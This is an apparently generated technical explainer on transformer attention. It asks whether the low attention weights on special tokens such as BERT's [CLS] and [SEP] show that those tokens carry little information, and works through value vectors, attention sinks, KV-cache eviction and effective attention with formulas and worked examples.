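# Do Low Attention Weights Show That Special Tokens Carry Little Information in Transformers?

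## What does an attention weight measure, and what is a special token?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors layer by layer. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which software splits a text before the network processes it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation, and nearly all large language models are now transformers. Much of the work in each layer is done separately at each position, and attention is the step that moves information between positions.

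Attention computes weighted sums, using weights between 0 and 1 that anyone with access to the model can extract. Many people read these weights as a ranking of tokens by importance. Special tokens mark where a text begins or ends and have little or no meaning of their own. Whether a small weight on a special token shows that it carries little information depends on what the weight measures and what "carries information" means.

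### How one attention head works

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and each compute their own weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Much of the early research on attention examined BERT, a language model from 2018 whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

A head starts from the current vector at each position and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position (the receiving position), the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every available token. These scores determine how much of each token's value vector goes into the output. For receiving position *i* and source token *j*:

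$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

*d* is the number of entries in a key, which is 64 in the original model. Dividing by the square root of *d* keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and then divides by the total to give the attention weight, α. Multiplying a token's value vector by its weight gives the token's contribution, and the head's output is the sum of these contributions.

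For example, suppose a head is computing its output at "barked" in a sequence of three tokens, and the scores (already divided by √*d*) are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 2 | 0.67 | (0.5, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| dog | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) |
| barked | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

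The output is (0.42, 0.58). The token "dog" adds a longer vector than the start marker does, even though it has little more than a third of the weight.

Another learned matrix then expands the head's output to the size of the vector already at "barked", and the model adds the two. Every head in a layer adds its output this way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector being added to the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a token's own vector stays there however small its attention weight on itself.

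Elhage and colleagues also point out that a head performs two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which tokens it moves information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves. An attention weight reflects only the first operation and is computed without the value vector, so the table needs a column for each.

### What a weight is relative to

The weights at one receiving position must sum to 1, so the weight on a token can fall even if the token itself doesn't change. If we add a fourth token with a score of 3 to the example and change nothing else, the weight on "dog" drops from 0.24 to 0.09. The lower weight correctly reflects that "dog" now contributes less to this head's output, but its value vector holds as much information as before.

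Softmax gives every available token a weight above zero, and a head's weights always sum to one, so the head must distribute its full weight even when no token matches the query well. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, report this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from many positions.

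Whether a weight is low also depends on the length of the text. The average weight in a sequence of 128 tokens is 1/128, or about 0.008. In a sequence of 128,000 tokens, the average is below 0.00001, so a weight of 0.001 is more than a hundred times the average. Calling a token's weight low therefore means little without comparing it to the average for that length.

A token has many attention weights, each belonging to one head, in one layer, at one receiving position. BERT's base version has 144 heads, so a token in a 128-token input has 144 × 128 = 18,432 weights. Any single figure for "the attention to" that token is an average or a sum over such a set, and the average can be low even when the weight is high in the one head that matters for some task. The weights also change with every input, and Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that they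 are not parameters of the model. They also warn that after the first layer, the vector at a word's position is already a mixture of several words, so a line between two words on an attention map joins two mixtures. This matters for special tokens because the vector at a separator's position in layer 8, for example, may contain much more than information about the separator.

### The special tokens

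A special token, in the narrow sense, is a vocabulary entry that a model's developers reserve for marking structure. The best-studied are BERT's [CLS] and [SEP]. Chat models have a larger set, because a conversation has more structure to mark. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* documents those of the Llama 4 models, and OpenAI (2025) lists seven for its gpt-oss models. The wider sense also covers punctuation and filler, which are ordinary vocabulary but mean little or nothing by themselves.

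| Token | Sense | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | narrow | Opens every BERT input; its final vector serves as a summary for classification |
| [SEP] | narrow | Closes a BERT input and separates two texts within it |
| [MASK] | narrow | Stands in for a word that BERT must predict during training |
| Beginning-of-sequence token | narrow | Marks the start of the prompt in many language models |
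| Chat-template markers | narrow | Mark where a message starts and ends, and set off the speaker's role from the message itself |
| Periods, commas | wider | Punctuate ordinary text |
| Filler | wider | Occupies positions between a question and its answer |

The chat template fits partly under each of the two senses. Its markers are reserved tokens, but the role names ("user", "assistant") are ordinary words. A marker can also indicate more than a boundary. In OpenAI's format, the model ends its output with one marker if the answer is complete and a different one if it is calling a tool, so the surrounding software can use the marker to distinguish the two cases.

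Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, add filler between a question and the slot for its answer to test whether a model uses the extra positions for computation. The filler consists of rows of dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet, which would not normally appear there.

According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, a classifier built on BERT takes the final vector at the [CLS] position as its input. No other token has to attend to [CLS] for that vector to determine the answer, so the attention that [CLS] receives in the last layer does not measure how much the classifier depends on it. *BERT* also warns that the vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model has been trained further on a particular task.

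[CLS] also differs from the beginning-of-sequence token, although both come first. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the vector at [CLS] can contain information from the whole text. GPT-style language models use a causal mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity and their weights to zero, so the first token can attend only to itself. If that token is always the same, its vector at each layer is the same for every prompt.

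### The inference under test, and its twin

Vaswani and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer, suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed attention maps in which some heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) gave the usual justification for interpreting models this way. They wrote that "an attention weight has a clear meaning", namely how much a word counts when the model computes the next vector for the current word. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, traces the popularity of attention maps to that idea. It also notes that other researchers dispute the idea and that the published pictures are often cherry-picked.

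People also use the same reading to explain individual predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) write in *Contribution Weights* that it is common to treat a large share of attention as evidence that a token matters, often without stating this assumption.

Engineers use attention weights to decide which tokens a language model keeps in memory. When generating text, the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its KV cache, which grows with every token. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Phi-3-mini, a small model whose parameters take up about 7 GB but whose cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 GB. Many methods for shrinking the cache add up the attention each token has received and delete the tokens with the lowest totals. These methods treat low attention as a sign that a token carries little information, and if that is wrong, the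 model loses information it needs.

People may infer from attention weights that a token receiving little attention carries little information (the low-weight inference), or that a token receiving a lot of attention carries a lot of information (the high-weight inference). Both would be sound if a token's weight were its importance, which is probably why people move from one to the other, but neither implies the other and they need different evidence. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, gives a counterexample to the high-weight inference. A head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors, so a head that puts most of its weight on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This is not evidence for or against the low-weight inference, since a counterexample to that would have to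 be a token that receives little attention but carries a lot of information.

Even critics of attention weights can still treat a negligible weight as enough to dismiss a token. Zhang and colleagues call attention weights an incomplete guide to importance, but their objection concerns tokens with *moderate* weights, which can matter a great deal if their value vectors are long or point in an unusual direction. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also argues that attention alone is insufficient, but makes "non-negligible attention" one of two conditions that an important token must meet.

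Special tokens are an awkward test case because they get a great deal of attention in many heads. Much of the literature on them therefore bears on whether high attention weights show that a token carries a lot of information. Rogers and colleagues also observe that some studies of attention between words have left special tokens out.

### Three things "little information" can mean

The most literal reading is about the token's contribution, which is the attention weight times the value vector. This is what the token adds to one head's output at one position. Of the three quantities, it is the closest to the attention weight, because the weight is one of its two factors. Researchers measure it at slightly different points. For example, Cunningham and Muça Cirone apply the output matrix to the value vector before measuring its length, so that the length reflects what reaches the residual stream.

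Someone who asks whether a token "knows" anything about the text is asking about input-specific information. Split the token's vector on input *x* into its average over all inputs and the deviation from that average:

$$v(x)=\bar v+\delta(x)$$

Only the deviation can carry information about *x*. If it is zero for every input, the vector is constant and carries none, however large its norm. Brauer and colleagues subtract an average over examples for a similar reason when they decode what a model represents at filler positions.

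A token's causal effect is how much the model's output changes when the token's vectors, or the attention to them, are changed. It covers every route from the token to the output, through all heads and layers, whereas the contribution covers a single step.

A token with a low attention weight can have a large causal effect, as an invented film-review classifier shows. One head adds a single number to the final position, and the classifier labels the review favourable if that number exceeds 0.6. The words of the review contribute between −1 and 1. The start marker always has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 6, so it contributes 0.6, and a review is labelled favourable if its words contribute more than zero. If the marker's value were set to zero, the words would have to contribute more than 0.6. Assuming their contributions are spread evenly over the range, the share of reviews labelled favourable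 would fall from 50% to 20%. Yet the marker's vector is identical for every review, so it carries no information about whether the critic liked the film.

Under a causal mask, the beginning-of-sequence token is such a constant. Its attention weight can still vary, because the weight also depends on the query at the receiving position and on the competing keys. The token's contribution can therefore vary from input to input, but the variation comes from elsewhere in the sequence.

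The reverse is just as possible. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, might recover the topic of a paragraph from the vector at [SEP] even if no later layer uses that information. Rogers and colleagues quote a warning from earlier work that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

What a study can detect therefore depends on which intervention it uses. Ablation removes or zeroes the token's vector, which takes away both the constant part and the deviation. In the film-review example, ablation changes 30% of the verdicts. A transplant replaces the vector with the one from a run on another input, so the constant part survives and only the deviation changes. Transplanting the start marker from one review to another changes no verdicts, because the two vectors are the same.

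## How much can a token with a small weight change what an attention head outputs?

A researcher can take a token out of an attention head in two ways. Zeroing sets the token's value vector to zero and leaves every attention weight unchanged. Deletion removes the token, so its weight passes to the remaining tokens. In both cases, an exact formula gives the change in the head's output, with the token's attention weight as a factor. This is the best argument for inferring that a token with a low weight carries little information. But the formulas cover one head at one receiving position, and people usually want to know about the whole model.

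### Zeroing and deletion

For one head and one receiving position, let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the weight on token *j* and *v<sub>j</sub>* its value vector. The head's output *a* is the sum of all the *p<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. Zeroing token *j* drops one term from this sum, which changes the output by exactly *p<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, the token's contribution.

Deletion adds a step. The remaining weights sum to 1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*, so the softmax scales each of them up by 1/(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) to bring the total back to 1:

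$$a_{-j}=\frac{a-p_jv_j}{1-p_j},\qquad a_{-j}-a=\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,(a-v_j)$$

Zhang and colleagues prove the formula on the right as a lemma for DropKV, their method for deleting tokens from the KV cache. In the formula, the effect of a token's value vector depends on its distance from the head's output, not on its length. If the value vector equals the output, deleting the token would change nothing even if it held half the weight, because the other tokens' values already average to the same vector.

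In the earlier "barked" example, the start marker has a weight of 0.67 and a value of (0.5, 0), and the head outputs (0.42, 0.58). Zeroing the marker's value changes the output to (0.09, 0.58). Deleting the marker instead changes it to (0.27, 1.73). The output's second component triples even though the marker contributed nothing to it, because "dog" and "barked" take over the marker's weight.

The fraction in the deletion formula grows without limit as the weight approaches 1, but the output also moves closer to *v<sub>j</sub>*, which compensates. If *m<sub>j</sub>* is the weighted mean of the other tokens' values, the formula simplifies to

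$$a_{-j}-a=p_j\,(m_j-v_j)$$

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove the same identity for attention that keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest weights. The total weight of the discarded tokens replaces *p<sub>j</sub>*, and their mean value replaces *v<sub>j</sub>*.

If no value vector in the head is longer than *C*, zeroing token *j* changes the output by at most *p<sub>j</sub>C*. Deleting it changes the output by at most 2*p<sub>j</sub>C*, since two vectors no longer than *C* can't be more than 2*C* apart. With *C* = 10 and a weight of 0.002, the limits are 0.02 and 0.04.

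Such a *C* exists in ordinary transformers. They normalise the vector at each position before computing values from it, and the value matrix is fixed after training, so no input can make a value vector arbitrarily long. The low-weight inference is therefore sound for a token's direct effect in one head if the weight is small compared with 1/*C*. The limit is often larger than necessary. Tzachristas and colleagues show that 2*C* can be replaced by the largest distance between a kept value vector and a discarded one, which is much smaller if the discarded vectors resemble the kept ones.

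### A light separator and a heavy sink

A token's effect on an attention head's output is limited by its weight and its value vector, and an attention map shows only the weight. For example, a separator might have a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of (0, 30), while the words share the remaining 0.98 and have a mean value vector of (1, 0). In another head, a sink might have a weight of 0.98 and a value vector of zero, while the words share the remaining 0.02.

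| | Separator | Sink |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Value vector | (0, 30) | (0, 0) |
| Mean value of the words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Head's output | (0.98, 0.6) | (0.02, 0) |
| Output after zeroing | (0.98, 0) | (0.02, 0) |
| Output after deletion | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The separator has a fiftieth of the weight but supplies all of the output's second coordinate. Deleting it shifts the output by 0.6, about half the output's length. Nothing in the softmax rules out a value vector thirty times as long as the words' mean, but that is an extreme assumption, and researchers have found that special tokens in BERT tend to have short value vectors.

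A value vector doesn't need to be that long if the other tokens' value vectors are zero in some direction. With a value of (0, 3), the separator would add only 0.06 to the second coordinate, but the words add nothing there, so a later layer could recover the 0.06 by multiplying it by a large learned number. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes a hand-built transformer that works this way. It decides whether a string starts with a particular symbol, and its second layer attends mostly but not entirely to the first position. This does no harm because the relevant entries in the other positions' value vectors are exactly zero. In a variant without those zeros, the first position's weight shrinks as the input grows, and in a long enough input the other positions outweigh it. According to the paper, exact zeros are unlikely in a trained model, so in practice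 a faint signal would be mixed with at least some noise.

The separator's contribution of 0.6 carries information about the specific input only if the separator's value vector varies with the input. If the weight stays at 0.02 but the value is (0, 30) when two sentences agree and (0, −30) when they contradict each other, the head outputs 0.6 or −0.6 in the second coordinate, and later layers can tell the two cases apart.

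Scores based only on attention weights can't detect how much a token changes a head's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes this point about two methods that rank heads by the attention they pay to relevant positions. Two heads with identical attention patterns but different output matrices get the same score, even if one writes the answer into the residual stream and the other writes almost nothing.

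The sink in the table has a high weight but contributes nothing to the output, so zeroing it has no effect. Deleting it shifts its weight to the words, which makes the output fifty times longer, from (0.02, 0) to (1, 0). The sink can therefore matter to the model without carrying any information, because it reduces the weight on the words.

*One Token Is Enough* trained diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in parallel, with an extra token for other tokens to attend to. The smaller model's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, rose from 55.28 to 63.44. With the extra token's value vector forced to zero in every layer, the score was 64.09. The benefit can't have come from what the token contributed to the attention heads' outputs, because a zero value vector adds nothing to them.

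Some sinks contribute more to the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose steadily as the vector shrank to zero. The first token's value vector is short there but points away from those of the other tokens, so it subtracts something from the output.

Zeroing and deletion can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about a heavily attended token. For a lightly attended token, they give nearly the same result, because the two outputs differ only by a factor of 1/(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*), which is 50 for the sink but only 1.02 for the separator.

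### Small compared with what?

Whether a weight is low depends on the length of the text, because the average weight among *n* tokens is 1/*n*. A token that outscores the others by a fixed amount also gets a smaller weight in a longer text. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token needs a score about ln(*n*) above the average of the others to get half the weight, which is 4.9 for 128 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. A token whose score is 5 above all the others gets a weight of 0.54 in the short text and 0.0012 in the long one. With a fixed cut-off of 0.01, it would count as important in the short text and negligible in the long one, even though the query matches its key equally well in both.

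Comparing a token's weight with 1/*n* can also mislead. If a sink takes 0.9 of a head's weight, the other tokens average about a tenth of 1/*n*. A comma with a weight of exactly 1/*n* then looks unremarkable, but it has about ten times the average weight of the non-sink tokens.

The ratio indicates how the token compares with its competitors, but a high ratio doesn't enlarge the token's contribution, which still can't exceed *p<sub>j</sub>C*. The comparison matters because in a long text each competitor's contribution is tiny too, and a token with a weight of 0.0012 may be the largest single contributor.

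Zhang and colleagues measured attention weights in three models with contexts of 128K tokens, where an equal share of attention (1/*n*) is about 0.0000076. For tens of thousands of combinations of layer, head and query position, they recorded the largest weight among the low-attention tokens that are candidates for deletion. The median of these largest weights was between 0.0000026 and 0.0000043, which is less than an equal share. The maximum was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the model. Most of the candidate tokens have negligible weights, but a few heads in early layers give one of them a substantial share.

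### Small weights add up

A group of tokens with small weights can change the output by much more than the limit for a single token. Suppose 100 tokens each have a weight of 0.002 and a value vector of length 1, so each contributes a vector of length 0.002. If the value vectors all point the same way, the contributions add up to a length of 0.2. If their directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the total length is about 0.02, because the length of a sum of *n* randomly directed vectors grows with the square root of *n*.

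Real value vectors fall between these cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 between the value vectors of tokens other than the first (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). At that similarity, the 100 tokens together contribute about 0.09, nearly half of the maximum. Because the vectors partly share a direction, the sum stays at about 0.09 even if the same total weight of 0.2 is split among 10,000 tokens, whereas with random directions it would fall to 0.002.

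Low-weight tokens can also hold most of the attention together. Tzachristas and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total weight outside the top *k* tokens, based on the score gap between the last token kept and the first one dropped. For 10,000 tokens with 32 kept, the gap must be about 15 to guarantee that the other 9,968 hold no more than 0.0001 in total. With a gap of 5, they can hold up to two thirds of the weight, even when each holds less than 0.0001.

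When tokens are deleted together, their shifts can cancel or reinforce each other:

$$\Delta(J)=\frac{\sum_{i\in J}p_i\,(a-v_i)}{1-P_J}$$

*J* is the deleted set and *P<sub>J</sub>* its total weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best set to delete is NP-hard, because the tokens' effects can cancel. They also checked how often complete cancellation could occur. In 91% of the sampled cases for two models and 76% for the third, all the low-attention tokens in the pool would push the output at least partly in one shared direction, so their effects couldn't cancel completely. The agreement was weak, and in the median case it guarantees only that roughly a tenth of the summed effects survives. Some agreement is also built in, since the same *a* appears in every difference *a* − *v<sub>i</sub>*.

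The combined weight of special tokens in the narrow sense matters mostly when an input has many of them. A BERT input has only one [CLS] and one or two [SEP] tokens, but a long chat has template markers around every message. Any long text also has hundreds of commas and periods, and their small weights can add up, so showing that each comma has a negligible weight doesn't show that a model could do without all the commas.

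A token's contributions also add up across heads. If a separator has a weight of 0.02 in each of 32 heads, and its contributions all point in the same direction, their sum can be up to 0.64 times as long as one value vector.

### What an average over heads hides

Attention maps often average the weights over all the heads in a layer or in the whole model. If one head of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.028. In a plot of averages, that token looks much like one that receives 0.028 from every head.

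In an extreme case, 32 heads each put their full weight on a different token. Averaging the heads gives each of these tokens a weight of 0.031, so the layer seems to have no preference among them. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) includes a proof that when heads attend to separate sets of tokens, averaging them spreads the attention out and obscures each head's pattern.

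This matters more when the heads that affect the answer attend differently from the rest. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) gives an example. A task vector is a vector that researchers insert into a model's hidden states to make it perform a task without being given examples. The paper identified the heads through which the inserted vector affected the answer and compared them with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The random heads attended mainly to the first token, while the key heads attended to it less and focused more on the last positions in the prompt. An average over all heads would mostly reflect heads that had little to do with the task.

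Some evidence, however, suggests that averages across heads are a reasonable guide to which large group of tokens a model attends to in long texts. *ProxyAttn* (2025) took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most in a long text and measured how much of another head's attention they captured. The overlap was very high in every layer except the first, so the method uses a few heads to estimate which tokens are important for all the heads. This is weaker evidence about a single separator, because two heads can attend to nearly the same 1,024 tokens and still differ completely on one of them.

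Taking the maximum weight over heads avoids the dilution that averaging causes, but it can overstate a token's influence. With 32 heads per layer and dozens of layers, almost any token will have a high weight in some head, perhaps one whose output changes nothing. Looking at each head separately is safer, but the weights still have to be considered together with the value vectors they multiply.

### Routes through other tokens and later layers

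A token can also affect a position indirectly, through other tokens' vectors. Suppose the final position attends to a separator with weight 0.001 and to a word with weight 0.6. If the word attended to the separator with weight 0.5 one layer earlier, the word's vector now contains part of what the separator supplied. If we ignore the matrices in between, the separator reaches the final position with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through the word and 0.001 directly, but the later layer's attention map shows only the 0.001 for the separator.

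A token's small contribution can also change where a later head attends, even if the token adds nothing directly to that head's output. For example, if a later head multiplies the free coordinate by 10 when it computes some token's score, the 0.6 that the separator added to that coordinate raises the score by 6. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, that token's weight relative to all the others grows by a factor of *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400, so a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.80.

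In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proves a limit that covers all these routes. If the model's parameters stay fixed while the input gets longer, exchanging one input symbol, other than the last, for a different one changes the final position's vector by at most a constant divided by *n*. Hahn first notes that the attention scores must lie between some −*A* and *A*, so no weight can exceed *e*<sup>2*A*</sup>/(*n* − 1). The proof then goes through the layers one at a time, adding the change that arrives directly from the exchanged symbol to the change that arrives through other positions the symbol has already affected.

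The constant in this limit can be too large for the limit to be useful, even though the limit looks like the low-weight inference for a whole network. The constant is *H*<sup>*L*</sup> × [2(1 + *e*<sup>2*A*</sup> + *F*)]<sup>2*L*</sup>, where *H* is the number of heads per layer, *L* is the number of layers, *A* is the upper limit on the scores, and *F* is the most that a layer's feed-forward step can magnify a difference. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a model of that size, under the mild assumptions that no score exceeds 1 and the feed-forward step magnifies nothing (*A* = *F* = 1), the constant is about 3 × 10<sup>43</sup>, so the limit restricts nothing in a text of realistic length.

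Hahn says that the result concerns inputs whose length grows without bound, and that a transformer may do well on shorter ones. The theorem also covers exchanging one symbol for another, not removing it. A beginning-of-sequence token that is the same in every input is never exchanged, so even a bound with a useful constant would not show how much the model depends on the token's presence. Measuring how much a real model depends on a lightly attended token requires an experiment on that model.

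## How much do BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] tokens contribute, given the attention they receive?

BERT's special tokens receive far more attention than most words. In early studies, researchers asked why, and whether these tokens contribute as much as their weights suggest. To find out, they had to measure the value vector of every token in the text. Their measurements also show how often a token with a small weight makes a large contribution.

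### Attention to [SEP] as a "no-op"

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Each consisted of [CLS], a paragraph, [SEP], the next paragraph and a final [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens together received more than half of all attention. An even spread over 128 tokens would have given them about 1.6%. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers to periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because [CLS] and [SEP] are in every input and are never masked during training, while periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

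The [SEP] positions gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. This is evidence against the explanation that [SEP] gathers a summary of its paragraph for other positions to use, because a position building a summary should attend to the whole paragraph.

In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the word that gets the most attention is the right verb 86.8% of the time. Words that aren't nouns have no such verb to find, and in this head they attend mostly to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, when a head's function doesn't apply.

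To test whether attention to [SEP] affects BERT's predictions, "What Does BERT Look At?" calculates how fast the model's error in predicting masked words changes as a single attention weight changes. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. Slightly more or less attention to it therefore makes almost no difference to the predictions.

Because a head's output is a weighted sum, the gradient has a simple form:

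$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot v_j$$

*L* is the error, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the gradient of the error with respect to the head's output at position *i*. A result near zero means that [SEP]'s value vector is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the predictions. The test therefore measures the value vector as much as the attention.

The gradient test doesn't show that BERT could work without [SEP]. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but deleting [SEP] would shift more than half of the attention weight in many heads to other tokens. The test also covers only masked-word prediction, not tasks that use the final [CLS] vector.

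### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the value vectors directly. They used 992 of the same kind of Wikipedia passages, with an average of 122 tokens. For each token, they applied the head's value and output matrices to the token's current vector, multiplied the result by the attention weight, and took the length:

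$$\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

This is the length of the token's contribution as it reaches the residual stream. (The *b* is a constant that many implementations add.)

[CLS], [SEP] and punctuation had noticeably large attention weights, as in the earlier study, but their contributions were small when measured by length, because their transformed vectors *f*(*x*) tend to be short where their weights are large. The table gives the rank correlation between the weights and the lengths of *f*(*x*), where −1 would mean that the order by weight is exactly the reverse of the order by length.

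| Tokens | Share of all weights measured | Correlation of weight with vector length |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| [SEP] | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| Periods and commas | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| All others | 89.2% | −0.06 |

Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for the no-op reading, and it also explains the gradient result.

The comparison probably makes [SEP] look a little less important than it is. The paper adds up the lengths of all the contributions from each kind of token, and the average passage has about 109 ordinary tokens but only two [SEP] tokens. Adding lengths ignores any cancelling between contributions, so it overstates the ordinary tokens' combined contribution. This is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, since the [SEP] vectors themselves are short.

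The vectors that enter the head differ less in length than the vectors that come out. Normalisation typically keeps the incoming vectors within about 12% of the average length. In the heads the paper examined, the head's matrices then stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others, which causes most of the variation in length. So when a token's transformed vector is short, that head has probably shrunk it, and the incoming vector may hold information that the head doesn't pass on.

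Common words show a similar pattern in BERT. More common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors (the rank correlation between length and rarity is 0.75), but their attention weights are almost unrelated to how common they are (0.06). Attention weights therefore tend to overstate how much commas and periods contribute.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and used their attention to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. In the best layer, the error rate against human annotations was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using contribution lengths. Like BERT's special tokens, the end-of-sentence token received heavy weights despite its short vectors.

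### When the weight is small

These results are mostly about large weights. To judge whether a low weight means a small contribution, it helps to know how much the transformed vectors vary in length within a head. On average, the standard deviation of their lengths is 22% of the mean, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length.

Attention weights vary far more than vector lengths do. In a passage of 122 tokens, the average weight is 0.0082. A token with a weight of 0.001 and a vector 1.22 times the average length contributes about 15% as much as a token with average weight and vector length. To contribute equally, it would need a vector more than eight times the average length.

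Vector lengths vary more in some heads. In the head with the most relative variation, they ran from 0.96 to 12.66, a factor of about 13. Even there, a token with less than a thirteenth of another token's weight always contributed less. In the head with the least variation, the lengths ran from 1.35 to 6.15. So in ordinary BERT heads a small weight usually means a small contribution. Neither of these heads has a vector like the invented separator's, which was thirty times as long as the words' mean.

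[SEP]'s correlation of −0.69 means that its vectors tend to be longer where its weights are low, so its contribution falls by less than its weight does. If the weight dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, a factor of 10, while the vector's length rose from 1 to 4, the contribution would shrink from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of only 2.5. However, the correlation pools all 144 heads, so it may mostly reflect differences between heads, and it doesn't show that [SEP]'s vector grows whenever its weight falls within a single head.

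### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues took a different approach to the same problem. They noticed that different sets of attention weights can give a head exactly the same output, which means that part of the weights has no effect. Suppose three tokens have one-number values of 1, 2 and 3:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| One set of weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 |
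| Another set | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Effective attention for both | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2 |

Token B's value is halfway between those of A and C, so moving weight from B to A and C in equal amounts doesn't change the head's output. Later layers therefore receive the same input with either set of weights.

In general, let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' transformed vectors, and *A* the matrix of attention weights. The weights split into two parts at right angles to each other:

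$$A=A^{\parallel}+A^{\perp},\qquad A^{\parallel}T=0$$

The first part adds nothing to the output, and the second part, *A*<sup>⊥</sup>, is the effective attention. In BERT, a head's value vectors have 64 entries, so the value vectors of more than 64 tokens must include redundant ones, and the first part can be large. With 64 tokens or fewer, effective attention is normally identical to ordinary attention. In Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the two became less alike as length increased.

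When Brunner and colleagues recomputed the 2019 study's averages using effective attention, the peak at [SEP] in the middle layers and the sharp peak at punctuation in layers 10 to 12 disappeared. In one example from a head in layer 4, the weights on both [CLS] and [SEP] vanished. The remaining weights included a link between two words, 48 positions apart, that referred to the same people. Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from one example.

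Effective attention is less suited to testing *low* weights. In the second set of weights above, token B supplies only 0.02 of the output of 2, yet its effective attention is 0.29, twice that of token A, which supplies 0.495. By definition, effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the head's output, so two tokens with the same value vector always get the same amount, even if one has a weight of 0.9 and the other almost none. High effective attention on a token with a low weight therefore doesn't show that the token contributed anything.

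Other researchers have questioned the method on different grounds. The original proof requires only that the alternative weights be positive and sum to 1, but a head can produce only the weights that its queries and keys allow. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) showed that this rules out some of the alternatives, so a head's output narrows down its weights more than the proof suggests, though it still doesn't determine them uniquely. Effective attention can also be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a version that always sums to 1 and argued that it can't be negative. That argument fails in the three-token example, where weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

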